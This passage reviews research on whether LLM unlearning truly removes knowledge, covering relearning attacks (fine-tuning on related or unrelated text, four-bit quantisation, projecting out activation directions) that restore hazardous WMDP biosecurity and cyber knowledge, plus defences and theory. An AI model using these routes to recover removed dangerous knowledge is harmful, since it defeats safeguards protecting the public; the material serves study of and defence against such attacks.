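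After unlearning with gradient difference, the test recovered few of the birthdays when the method could reach the weights that held them, but most of them when it could not. The test can evidently find hidden birthdays, which makes it more credible that the low recovery in the main experiment reflects removal. It is less clear that the planted case resembles the ways facts become hidden in models when nobody arranges it.

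Xiao and colleagues use the same retraining test in a 2026 analysis of which parts of a model's activations change during unlearning. They judge recovery by accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining rather than by the rise in accuracy, which is hard to interpret when methods start from different scores.

### Recovery from loosely related text

Deeb and Roger's test needs many separate facts of the same kind. Hu and colleagues tested whether a model would recover a specific piece of information after retraining on related text that omits it. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, forget ten of the fictitious TOFU authors. They then chose one book for each author and retrained the model on material about the authors that didn't mention those titles.

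A model was made to unlearn facts about a fictional author, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, whose books include *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. It then gave the second title as "Tensor Law". After retraining on questions and answers that mention only the first book, it gave "Le Petit Sultan" again. In a similar experiment, a Llama model that had unlearned Harry Potter named "Emily" as the character who campaigns for house-elves. After Hu and colleagues retrained it on excerpts from the books with every sentence about Hermione Granger removed, it named Hermione.

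A model is unlikely to have invented either name. Retraining recovered the names in more than 70% of cases when the unlearning had been shallow, and less often the longer the unlearning had gone on. On TOFU, the success rate fell at every depth of unlearning once retraining went past 40 steps.

These results complicate the exception for facts learned by fine-tuning. The model also learned TOFU's facts about fictitious authors by fine-tuning, yet gradient ascent often only suppressed those facts. How much a method changes the model probably matters at least as much as how the model learned the facts.

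Hu and colleagues also had a Llama model memorise a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, and then made it unlearn the passage. To test recall, they gave the model the first half of an extract and scored how much of the original wording it reproduced, from 0 to 1. The score was 0.84 before unlearning and 0.19 after gradient ascent. Retraining on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, with no text from the passage, brought it back to 0.78. Those facts could not have taught the model J. K. Rowling's wording, so this is strong evidence that the wording had stayed in the weights, although it rests on only 15 extracts.

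The results for WMDP are weaker evidence. Hu and colleagues removed the answer choices, let the model answer freely and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10. Gradient ascent lowered Zephyr-7B's average from 5.92 to 1.27, and retraining on general public information about related subjects raised it to 6.2. Llama-3-8B's average fell from 3.69 to 2.41 and then rose to 4.0. Hu and colleagues had checked that the retraining text did not answer the test questions directly, but both models finished above their original scores, which suggests that some of the gain was new, perhaps a better style of answering. Retraining the original model on the same text, as Deeb and Roger do, would separate new gains from recovered knowledge.

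How recovery is graded also matters, because the same model can look recovered on one test and not on another. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU-treated model's performance on multiple-choice questions but could not get it to complete sentences properly.

In a small artificial experiment, Hu and colleagues showed that recovery can depend heavily on the connections between facts. They had Llama-2-7b memorise long strings of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred. After unlearning, the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on the strings only as far as "Anthony", so that "Mark" never appeared in the retraining text. If the pair had occurred seven times in the original strings, the model produced it again in every test. With five occurrences it did so in 97% of tests, with three in 23%, and with one in none.

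### Recovery from unrelated text

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, fine-tuned unlearned models on small samples of text not directly related to the test. They compared RMU and NPO with ordinary safety training, in which a model learns to refuse questions on a subject. All three methods had lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 64.4% to just under 30%. Fine-tuning on a small part of the retain set, which is built to exclude the forgotten material, raised accuracy to 61.6% for RMU, 57.0% for safety training and 52.7% for NPO. MMLU scores fell by less than two points. With a larger sample, all three models recovered completely.

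Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning, much like safety training, obscures knowledge without erasing it. They could also restore the RMU model without training it. Projecting certain directions out of its activations, as interpretability researchers do for ablation, brought accuracy to 64.7%. They found these directions by comparing the unlearned model with the original, so a little information came from outside, but one direction per layer can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions.

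NPO was more resistant, with a score of 45.1% after the same treatment, which Łucki and colleagues interpret as a sign of deeper unlearning. But NPO also did more damage to the model, lowering its MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it to 57.1%.

In August 2026 a researcher repeated the fine-tuning test on newer models, with text even further from biology. The researcher took six published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each of which had unlearned the biosecurity material by a different method, and fine-tuned them all on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The original model scores 73.2% on the biosecurity questions.

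| Unlearning method | Biosecurity questions, before | After mathematics | MMLU, before | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU, variant (ILU-RMU) | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO, variant (NPO-ILU) | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| Training to say "I don't know" (IDK-AP) | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

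The result for RMU is unusually clear because school mathematics teaches no biology, yet the model's biosecurity score rose by 41 points while its general score fell slightly. After correction for guessing, the model regained 92% of the original model's biosecurity score.

The gradient difference model, by contrast, scored 24.9% on MMLU before the fine-tuning, no better than chance, so it had lost the ability to answer questions on any subject. Fine-tuning on mathematics restored its general ability, and its biosecurity score rose too, to 54.1%. The model can't have learned biology from mathematics, so any biology it now knows was still in its weights. But a model with general knowledge can often rule out wrong answers on a subject it has never studied, so an unknown part of the 54.1% may not reflect the forgotten material. The right comparison would be an equally capable model whose pretraining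 data excluded the subject.

A second warning is that a damaged model can choose the right option for no good reason. WMDP is usually scored by which of the four options the model gives the highest probability, so the researcher also had the models write out answers. This test mainly covered models that had recovered after a direction was subtracted, as in Łucki and colleagues' experiment. Among the questions that had changed from wrong to right, only 40% of the RMU model's answers and 47% of its variant's came with sound reasoning. In the rest, the text either contradicted the chosen option or did not support it.

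The other half of the recovery may still be real. Even on questions that the same two models had answered correctly all along, only 63% and 60% of the answers had sound reasoning, so much of the confusion was there before the attempt at recovery. The samples were also small. Still, the figures suggest that multiple-choice accuracy overstates how much usable knowledge has returned. The problem is worse for NPO and its variant, because both produce incoherent text whatever the question.

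### Recovery by rounding the weights

Quantisation adds no information to the model, whereas all the fine-tuning experiments add some, even if it is irrelevant. It stores each weight with fewer binary digits, so that a large model takes up less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that developed NPO, found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this routine step can undo unlearning.

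In the simplest form of quantisation, every weight $w$ in a block moves to the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

$$\hat{w}=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight in the block is 200, the step is 25 with four bits and about 1.6 with eight. Suppose that unlearning has changed a weight from 30 to 35. With four bits both numbers round to 25, and the change is gone. With eight bits they round to 29.7 and 34.4, and most of it survives.

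Unlearning tends to change a model's weights only slightly, because its designers want to leave the rest of the model alone. The highest learning rate in common unlearning benchmarks is about a thirtieth of the one Meta used to pretrain Llama 3 8B. Most weights therefore round to the same four-bit values in the unlearned model as in the original. Zhang and colleagues found that, with unlearning methods that include some protection for knowledge meant to be kept, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before four-bit quantisation and 83% after it.

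Their experiment with the Harry Potter novels shows the pattern. The scores measure how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the book, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After gradient ascent with a retain penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| After NPO with a retain penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
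| After gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |

At full precision, the models unlearned with a retain penalty behave just like the retrained model. Rounding their weights to four bits makes them behave like the original model, but the same rounding hardly changes the retrained one. Rounding can't add the text of a novel to a model, so the text must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

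Later work supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation, but the failure is no longer universal. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also attributes the failure to small changes that vanish in rounding, and proposes putting the changes into adapters, small sets of extra weights. This may create another problem, since Hu and colleagues found unlearning through adapters particularly easy to reverse by fine-tuning. Several other recent methods also pass the test. With the method in *KUDA* (2026), neither four-bit nor eight-bit rounding brought consistent recovery. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the model scored 0.87 on verbatim text from the novels after four-bit rounding, compared with 14.0 for the retrained model. In September 2026, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes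 Interaction* still treated recovery by quantisation as a problem to solve, and reported a method that consistently reduces it.

A method can pass the test without removing the knowledge. Its changes may be too large for rounding to erase and still only block a fact. In the eight-bit results, the models in the second and third rows pass even though their weights still contain the text of the novels.

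### Models that are too damaged to recover

A model unlearned with gradient ascent alone also passes the quantisation test, with zeros throughout, but it scores zero on the knowledge it was supposed to keep too. Zhang and colleagues call the apparent success misleading because the model has stopped working.

General damage to a model can also look like removal of knowledge in a relearning test. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, fine-tuned 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same small sample of documents from the forget set. The RMU model's accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions rose from 32.9% to 69.4%, almost exactly the original model's 69.8%. The gradient ascent model's accuracy stayed at 24.7%, but it also scored only 26.8% on general questions, compared with 65.7% for the original model.

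Because the documents come from the forget set, fine-tuning on them may have retaught the models some answers, but this effect was probably small. Three of the 11 methods had left the model practically unchanged, and the same fine-tuning raised those models' biosecurity scores by less than one point. They were still getting three in ten questions wrong, so they should have gained more if the documents had contained many of the answers.

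TRIAGE, the framework that Ataee and Triantafillou propose, measures collapse from the inside. For each text $x$ in a set, let $g_i(x;\theta)$ be how steeply the model's loss changes with weight $i$. TRIAGE averages the squares of these slopes over the set, and measures how much the resulting pattern $S$ shifts between the original weights $\theta$ and the unlearned weights $\theta'$:

$$S_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[g_i(x;\theta)^2\big],\qquad \text{shift}=\frac{\lVert S(\theta')-S(\theta)\rVert}{\lVert S(\theta)\rVert}$$

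A treatment that affects only its target should produce a large shift on forget-set text and a small one on unrelated text. RMU produced shifts of 7% on the forget set and 0.2% on Wikipedia articles. Gradient ascent produced a larger shift on Wikipedia articles (15%) than on the forget set (4%).

On Llama-3.1-8B, models that had hardly changed recovered nothing, since they had lost nothing. Models with a large shift on the forget set and a small one elsewhere regained between 6 and 30 percentage points, averaged over the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions. The collapsed models regained about one point at most. A recovery of zero can therefore mean that the treatment did nothing or that it destroyed the model, and the scores from before retraining are needed to tell which.

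Collapse doesn't always look permanent either, and models with the same score after unlearning can differ in how much a little training restores. Gradient ascent and gradient difference both reduced Zephyr-7B to chance on the forgotten subjects, with identical scores. After the same fine-tuning, the gradient ascent model gained 16.5 points and the gradient difference model gained 0.3. Some of the 16.5 points may be general repair, as with the mathematics problems.

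### What a failed recovery leaves open

Like any attempt to read facts out of the weights, retraining can show that held-out facts are present but not that they are absent. The reason is clearest in the quantity that Deeb and Roger would ideally measure. For an unlearning method $U$, this is the accuracy on V that the best possible attack could reach:

$$\max_{A}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{Accuracy}_V\big(A_T(U(\theta))\big)\big]$$

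Here $A_T$ is any procedure that starts from the unlearned weights and may use the facts in T, and the average is over ways of dividing the facts. Retraining on T is one such procedure, so its result is a lower bound, which a better attack can raise.

In several of these experiments, a weak attack would have led to the wrong conclusion. In Łucki and colleagues' experiment, training the NPO model on a small sample of unrelated text did not restore its knowledge, but training it on a larger sample restored it completely. In Hu and colleagues' TOFU experiment, retraining for too long recovered less than stopping earlier. Retraining never recovered their pair of names that occurred only once, and the experiment does not show whether unlearning had erased the pair or whether its link to the rest of the text was too weak for retraining to recover it.

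Recovery also shows that the knowledge was still present only if three conditions hold. The retraining set T must not reveal the answers in the test set V, the model must do better than one that was never trained on the facts in V but received the same retraining, and its correct answers should not just be lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. For facts learned in pretraining, researchers can check the second condition only indirectly.

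In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed the gradient-based methods published up to mid-2026 and found none that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They also point out that the standard benchmarks can't certify removal against someone trying to recover the knowledge.

Convincing evidence of removal would require a model that still works, that recovers the facts no better than a model never trained on them after either light or heavy retraining, and that shows no trace of them on a test known to find hidden facts of the same kind. The experiment that used gradient difference to unlearn random birthdays comes closest, although the model had only just learned them. The model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on other questions, its recovery rate was near what a never-trained model would get, and the planted birthdays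 show that the test could have found hidden ones.

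## Why relearning some facts restores others

Retraining a language model on one set of facts can bring back unrelated ones. Something similar happens to people. *Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) describes an experiment in which participants learned the positions of letters on a rearranged keyboard, partly forgot them and then relearned some of them. They also got better at the positions they had not relearned, an effect Stone and Jupp call free-lunch learning. Some studies of people have failed to find it, but Stone and Jupp proved that it usually happens in a simple kind of neural network.

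The network is linear, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the input numbers. It learns two groups of associations between inputs and target outputs, partly forgets both, and relearns only the second group. Every weight can contribute to every association, so relearning the second group also changes the outputs for the first.

### A network with two weights

Let the weights be $a$ and $b$, and let the two inputs be $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, so the outputs are $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. If the targets are $1$ and $\sqrt{2}$, only the weights $(1,1)$ produce both.

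Suppose first that forgetting is random drift. The weights move by $p$ and $q$, with every direction equally likely, and the squared error on the first association becomes $p^2$. To relearn the second association, the network takes the shortest route back to weights that add up to 2, so it subtracts $(p+q)/2$ from each. The first weight is then off by $(p-q)/2$, and the expected error on the first association has halved:

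$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{p-q}{2}\right)^2\right]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]+\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{4}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{2}$$

This is only an average. After a drift of (0.6, 0.2), relearning reduces the error from 0.36 to 0.04, but after a drift of (0.2, −0.6), it raises the error from 0.04 to 0.16. With these two inputs, relearning helps for about 65% of drift directions. For two weights, Stone and Jupp give an average of 68% over all pairs of inputs, and they proved that this figure approaches 100% in large networks that have learned correspondingly many associations. *Free-lunch learning and directional distributions in artificial neural networks* (Jupp and Stone, 2008) later showed that the chance of relearning raising the error is at most 4 divided by the number of relearned associations, so at most 1% if there are 400.

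A network can also forget because its weights shrink towards zero. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, proved that relearning some associations then increases the error on the others on average. Relearning can still help in individual cases. If weights of (1, 1) shrink by half to (0.5, 0.5), the error on the first association is 0.25. Relearning the second association adds 0.5 to each weight, which restores (1, 1) and reduces that error to zero.

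If the first target is −1 instead of 1, the correct weights are (−1, 3), which shrink to (−0.5, 1.5), and the error is again 0.25. Relearning again adds 0.5 to each weight, but this gives (0, 2) and raises the error to 1. If the two targets are equally likely, relearning raises the expected error from 0.25 to 0.5.

In both cases relearning raises the first output by 0.5, because the two inputs overlap. This moves the output closer to a target of 1 but further from a target of −1, and the harm is larger than the gain when measured by squared error. In simulations with 100 weights and 50 associations in each group, Stone and Jupp found that the average harm grew with the amount of shrinkage, consistent with their proof.

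Random drift in a network's weights destroys some information, while halving every weight destroys none, because doubling them all would restore the network exactly. Yet relearning part of the material helps with the rest after drift and, on average, hurts it after halving. Whether relearning some facts restores others therefore depends on what caused the loss, and a retraining test on the halved network would wrongly suggest that the original associations were gone.

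### From small networks to large ones

In Stone and Jupp's theory, relearning some associations can restore others even if they are unrelated. If the same neurons encoded both unicycling and French, they write, relearning to unicycle could improve someone's French. The example comes from *Unicycling Helps Your French* (1996), in which Harvey and Stone found that training a network on new, unrelated associations usually improves its imperfect recall of old ones. They attributed this to the many dimensions in which weights can move. Stone and Jupp describe this kind of recovery as usually small and temporary. They also proved that, after drift, learning new associations helps less on average than relearning old ones.

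These results are a precedent for the recovery of biosecurity knowledge after training on school mathematics, but random drift can't explain recovery on that scale. Under drift, relearning $n_2$ associations in a network with $n$ weights removes a fraction $n_2/n$ of the expected error on the others, which is one half in the example. Relearning 90 associations removes 90% of the error if the network has 100 weights, but only 9% if it has 1,000, because relearning doesn't correct drift in the surplus weights. Deeb and Roger retrained a model with eight billion weights on 628 facts, a fraction of less than one in ten million. The comparison is rough, because a language model is not linear and one fact constrains more than one output, but such a small fraction is hard to reconcile with recovery rates of at least 88%.

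In the first shrinkage case of the two-weight example, recovery was complete because the weights had moved exactly along the direction (1, 1), and relearning the second association pushes them along that same direction. This suggests that an unlearning method that blocks many facts by moving the weights in a few shared directions would be just as easy to reverse. Retraining on some of the facts would correct those directions and restore the other facts too.

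### Recovery from the retain set alone

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, worked with image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. In one experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They avoided ordinary ones because a classifier can recognise most of those without having trained on them, so unlearning them would have no measurable effect.

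A model retrained without the 500 pictures recognised just under half of them. Several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about the same accuracy. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the retain set alone, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. The retrained model stayed at about 50%, while several of the unlearned models rose to nearly 100%. The same fine-tuning didn't improve the retrained model, so the others can't have learned to recognise the forgotten pictures from the retain set.

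Recovery was slightly weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues used new pictures instead of the retain set. This fits Stone and Jupp's result that relearning old associations helps more than learning new ones, although their proof covers only linear networks.

Siddiqui and colleagues found two properties of the weights that predicted resistance to recovery. One was the distance between the original and the unlearned model:

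$$\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_i(\theta'_i-\theta_i)^2}$$

Methods that left the model close to its starting point were the easiest to reverse. Reversibility was also related to linear mode connectivity, which is tested by mixing the weights of two models in varying proportions, from all of the first to all of the second, and measuring the accuracy of each mixture. The models are linearly connected if accuracy stays high throughout, and there is a barrier between them if it collapses at some point. A barrier separated the original model from the retrained one and from the more resistant unlearned ones, but not from a model treated with SCRUB, one of the methods that failed.

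Researchers built methods to test whether distance from the original model or a barrier between the two models mattered more for resisting recovery. One method pushed the unlearned model as far from the original as possible while keeping its accuracy on the retain set. Another, which created a barrier but left the two models fairly close together, resisted recovery less well, so distance was the better predictor.

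Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. In the two-weight network, changing $b$ by any amount leaves the first output unchanged, so a model could move a long way without losing a particular fact. The models that resisted best were also the least accurate on new pictures.

Weight Distortion, one of the most resistant methods, adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes the model on the retain set. This amounts to random drift followed by relearning everything except the forget set. According to the theory of free-lunch learning, such relearning should also restore the forget set, but only a little if the network has many surplus weights. This classifier had about 11 million weights for 49,500 retained pictures, so the method's resistance is compatible with the theory, though nobody has extended the theory to networks of this kind.

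Methods that shrink weights while fine-tuning on the retain set also resisted recovery better than those that act on the model's outputs, which is consistent with the result on shrinkage. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a newer method that combines shrinkage and noise by repeatedly averaging the current weights with random ones. Enough repetitions would turn the model into an untrained network.

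### Changes along shared directions

Xiao and colleagues used principal component analysis to look for shared directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. This method finds the direction along which activations vary most across pieces of text, then the direction of most remaining variation, and so on. On forget-set text, the first few directions, called the dominant components, accounted for the great majority of the variation. The many other directions are called the minor components.

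Unlearning changed activations mostly along the dominant components. Retraining then reversed those changes far more fully than changes along the minor ones, often by more than 90%. Xiao and colleagues proved two theorems that account for this in a simplified model of training. According to the first, the average squared change that unlearning makes along a component is proportional to how much the activations vary along it, apart from a small amount of noise. The second concerns how much of that change retraining reverses:

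$$\text{recovery}_k\approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. When a dominant component is 95% recovered, a component with a hundredth of the variance is only 3% recovered, and would need a hundred times as many steps to reach 95%. Dominant components recover faster because examples with a common feature push the weights the same way, so their updates add up. This makes the shared directions the quickest to change in unlearning and the quickest to restore.

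The second theorem assumes that the retraining text varies along the same main directions as the forget set. Both theorems also treat the model's behaviour as changing linearly with its weights, so they are closer to Stone and Jupp's theory than one might expect given the model's size.

To test the explanation, Xiao and colleagues designed minor-component unlearning (MCU), which subtracts the average activation direction and the top few dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a method that pushes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks towards right angles with their original values. They also combined it with CIR, an existing technique for removing dominant components from the weight updates themselves. The table gives percentage accuracy after unlearning, followed by accuracy on held-out facts after Deeb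 and Roger's retraining test.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biosecurity | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 30.7 → 37.4 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 31.7 → 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
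| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

With the strongest combination, the model ended at 26.4% on the biosecurity questions, close to guessing. Its MMLU score fell by less than a point, so general damage does not explain the low biosecurity score.

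MCU alone did much less, lowering accuracy after retraining by 9.4 points in one case and by less than four in the other five. The effect should have been larger if confining the change to minor components were enough to prevent recovery. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting weight updates can still affect the dominant components. CIR filters those updates directly, and most of the gain in the table comes from CIR or from the two techniques together. The results still support the general explanation, because both techniques steer unlearning away from dominant components.

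A control experiment supports this more directly. Starting from MLP Breaking with CIR, Xiao and colleagues removed either the dominant directions or an equal number of middle-ranking or random ones. After retraining, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 31.6% with the dominant directions removed, 36.9% with the middle-ranking ones removed, and 37.6% with the random ones removed. It was 37.2% with none removed, so removing random directions made practically no difference.

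According to the formula, changes to minor components take longer to reverse but can still be reversed. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even unlimited retraining could not reliably rebuild these components, because updates along their directions differ from example to example and cancel out. Even if retraining cannot rebuild them, the weights might still hold the facts.

### Similar wording

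Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that when relearning some facts in a forget set restores others, similar wording matters more than a shared topic. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had seemed to point to topic, because text on the forgotten subject restored the most forgotten knowledge.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues first re-examined BLUR. Its retraining texts differed in length, so a single pass gave some models more training steps than others. When they gave every model the same number of steps and recorded its best score during retraining, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as text about Harry.

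They then separated topic from wording in TOFU, using questions that ask for the full names of fictitious authors. A model first unlearned everything about ten authors, including Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. One retraining set asked other things about the same authors, such as where Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for full names in the same form of words, but the names of different authors, whom the model had not unlearned. Their measure of similarity between two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ was

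$$1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other and $|s|$ is the length of a sentence. The second retraining set was nearly twice as similar to the target questions as the first, with an average score of 0.45 compared with 0.23.

With all three unlearning methods, retraining on the similarly worded questions restored more names than retraining on the questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a little retraining on the similarly worded questions brought the forgotten names back, while the questions about the same authors restored none, even though they contain those names. The retraining data included "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", but the model still did not give that name when asked for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City.

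Yoon, Hong and colleagues explain this recovery by separating each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. As unlearning continued, the model's loss on the template rose faster than its loss on the name, so unlearning was increasingly suppressing the wording of the answer. Retraining on other authors' names restores the template, and the model can then produce the forgotten names again. In the unlearned model, training on similarly worded questions also changed the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten questions.

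The two retraining sets differ in more than wording, because one asks for names and the other doesn't. To reduce this concern, a second experiment by Yoon, Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to rephrase the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, retraining on other authors' names no longer restored the forgotten ones. The questions had kept their meaning, so the uniform wording had made recovery easy. The model also kept more of its knowledge about the other authors.

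This may also explain some of the recovery that seemed to come from a shared topic. Hu and colleagues restored a forgotten TOFU book title by retraining on other questions about its author, but the retraining text shared the question-and-answer format of the forgotten material as well as its topic.

### Sharpness

A fourth explanation concerns the model's surroundings in the space of possible weights. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which every point is a setting of the weights. If the unlearned model is at a sharp spot, a small movement in the wrong direction brings the knowledge back. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, therefore train the model to stay unlearned even after the worst small change to its weights:

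$$\min_\theta\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)\right]$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the unlearning loss, which is low when the model does badly on the forget set, $\ell_r$ is the loss on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The change $\delta$ can have any direction but a length of at most $\rho$. For small $\rho$, the inner step is roughly the same as adding a penalty for the slope of the landscape:

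$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\approx \ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert$$

This technique, sharpness-aware minimisation or SAM, was already in use for other purposes. Fan and colleagues combined it with NPO on Zephyr-7B and the WMDP biosecurity questions. With or without SAM, unlearning reduced accuracy to 26%. They then retrained both models on a few examples from the forget set:

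| Retraining | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 63% | 41% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61% | 50% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63% | 55% |

SAM slows recovery considerably but doesn't stop it. It also helped when the retraining text was news, mathematics or film reviews. Adding SAM to NPO reduced general ability only slightly, lowering the MMLU score from 44% to 42%.

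Fan and colleagues also plotted the loss landscape, which was sharp around the NPO model and much smoother around the model with SAM. However, they plotted it along only two random directions out of billions, and it could still be steep along the few that retraining follows. The measured resistance is therefore better evidence than the plots, but it has not been consistent across experiments. When Xiao and colleagues added SAM to several methods on Llama-3.1-8B, it sometimes reduced recovery slightly and often lowered general ability.

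### Where the explanations conflict

The TOFU experiments compare topic and wording directly, and wording explains the recovery better there, but it can't explain every case. Training on school mathematics problems restored most of what an RMU-treated model had lost, even though those problems resemble multiple-choice questions about biosecurity in neither topic nor form. RMU uses one random direction for all hazardous text, so any training that happens to weaken that direction's effect could restore all the facts at once. Łucki and colleagues restored such a model by projecting out directions in its activations, which supports this explanation.

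The explanation based on wording may be a special case of the one based on shared directions. Many examples share a phrase that occurs in every answer, so the phrase probably contributes to the dominant components. If so, rephrasing the forget set and subtracting the dominant components both force unlearning to act on what is specific to each fact.

A sharp loss landscape means that a small change to the weights is enough to bring the knowledge back, but it doesn't explain why training on a few unrelated facts produces the right change. Shared directions would explain that, and sharpness along those directions would then be part of the same explanation. Xiao and colleagues' weak results for SAM are evidence against smoothing as a general remedy, though they used a different test and a different model from Fan and colleagues.

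The evidence for distance comes only from image classifiers, and at least one of their properties does not carry over to language models. Siddiqui and colleagues found that rounding the weights, which restored forgotten text in language models, did not restore what their classifiers had forgotten, even when the weights had moved only a little and fine-tuning easily restored it. They suspect that language models are more vulnerable because they have many more weights, each of which changes very little. Proofs of free-lunch learning and its reverse cover only linear networks. The experiments on shared directions, wording and sharpness used language models, most with seven to nine billion weights, but the main test of wording used facts the model had learned in fine-tuning, not in pretraining.

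## Ablation and self-repair

How permanently ablation removes a component from a model depends on whether the researcher changes the weights and whether anyone trains the model again afterwards.

An ablation applied only while the model runs is a temporary block, like a drug that inactivates part of an animal's brain until it wears off. This is true of ablating any direction, including one that represents a moral concept.

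A researcher can also make an ablation permanent by editing the weights, for example by setting to zero the weights that carry an attention head's output. Temporary ablation that replaces the same output with zero on every run produces exactly the same behaviour, so no behavioural test can distinguish the two models. However, only the edited model has lost the information in those weights.

If the model is trained after the deletion, its remaining parts can change to compensate. The recovered ability might come from information that survived elsewhere in the model or from the new training data, and the score alone does not show which.

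### Compensation within a single run

A model can lose a component it normally relies on and still give nearly the same answer, even without retraining. This is called self-repair. The weights stay the same, but the later layers receive a different input, and the resulting change in their output partly makes up for the missing component.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally, to a Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind with seven billion weights and 32 layers. For each layer they measured a direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output raises the score (or logit) of the model's answer, and a total effect, which is how far that score falls when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. For most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.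 It ought to be at least as large, because ablating a layer should also disrupt the later layers that use its output.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated the 18th attention layer, the 20th contributed more to the answer than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less when an attention layer was no longer raising it. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, the layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated.

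This model showed self-repair even though it had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and so trains a network to work without them. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may occasionally break components by accident, with the same result.

Whole layers are large pieces to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several models while the models read ordinary text. They defined

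$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head that contributes 0.5 is ablated and the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

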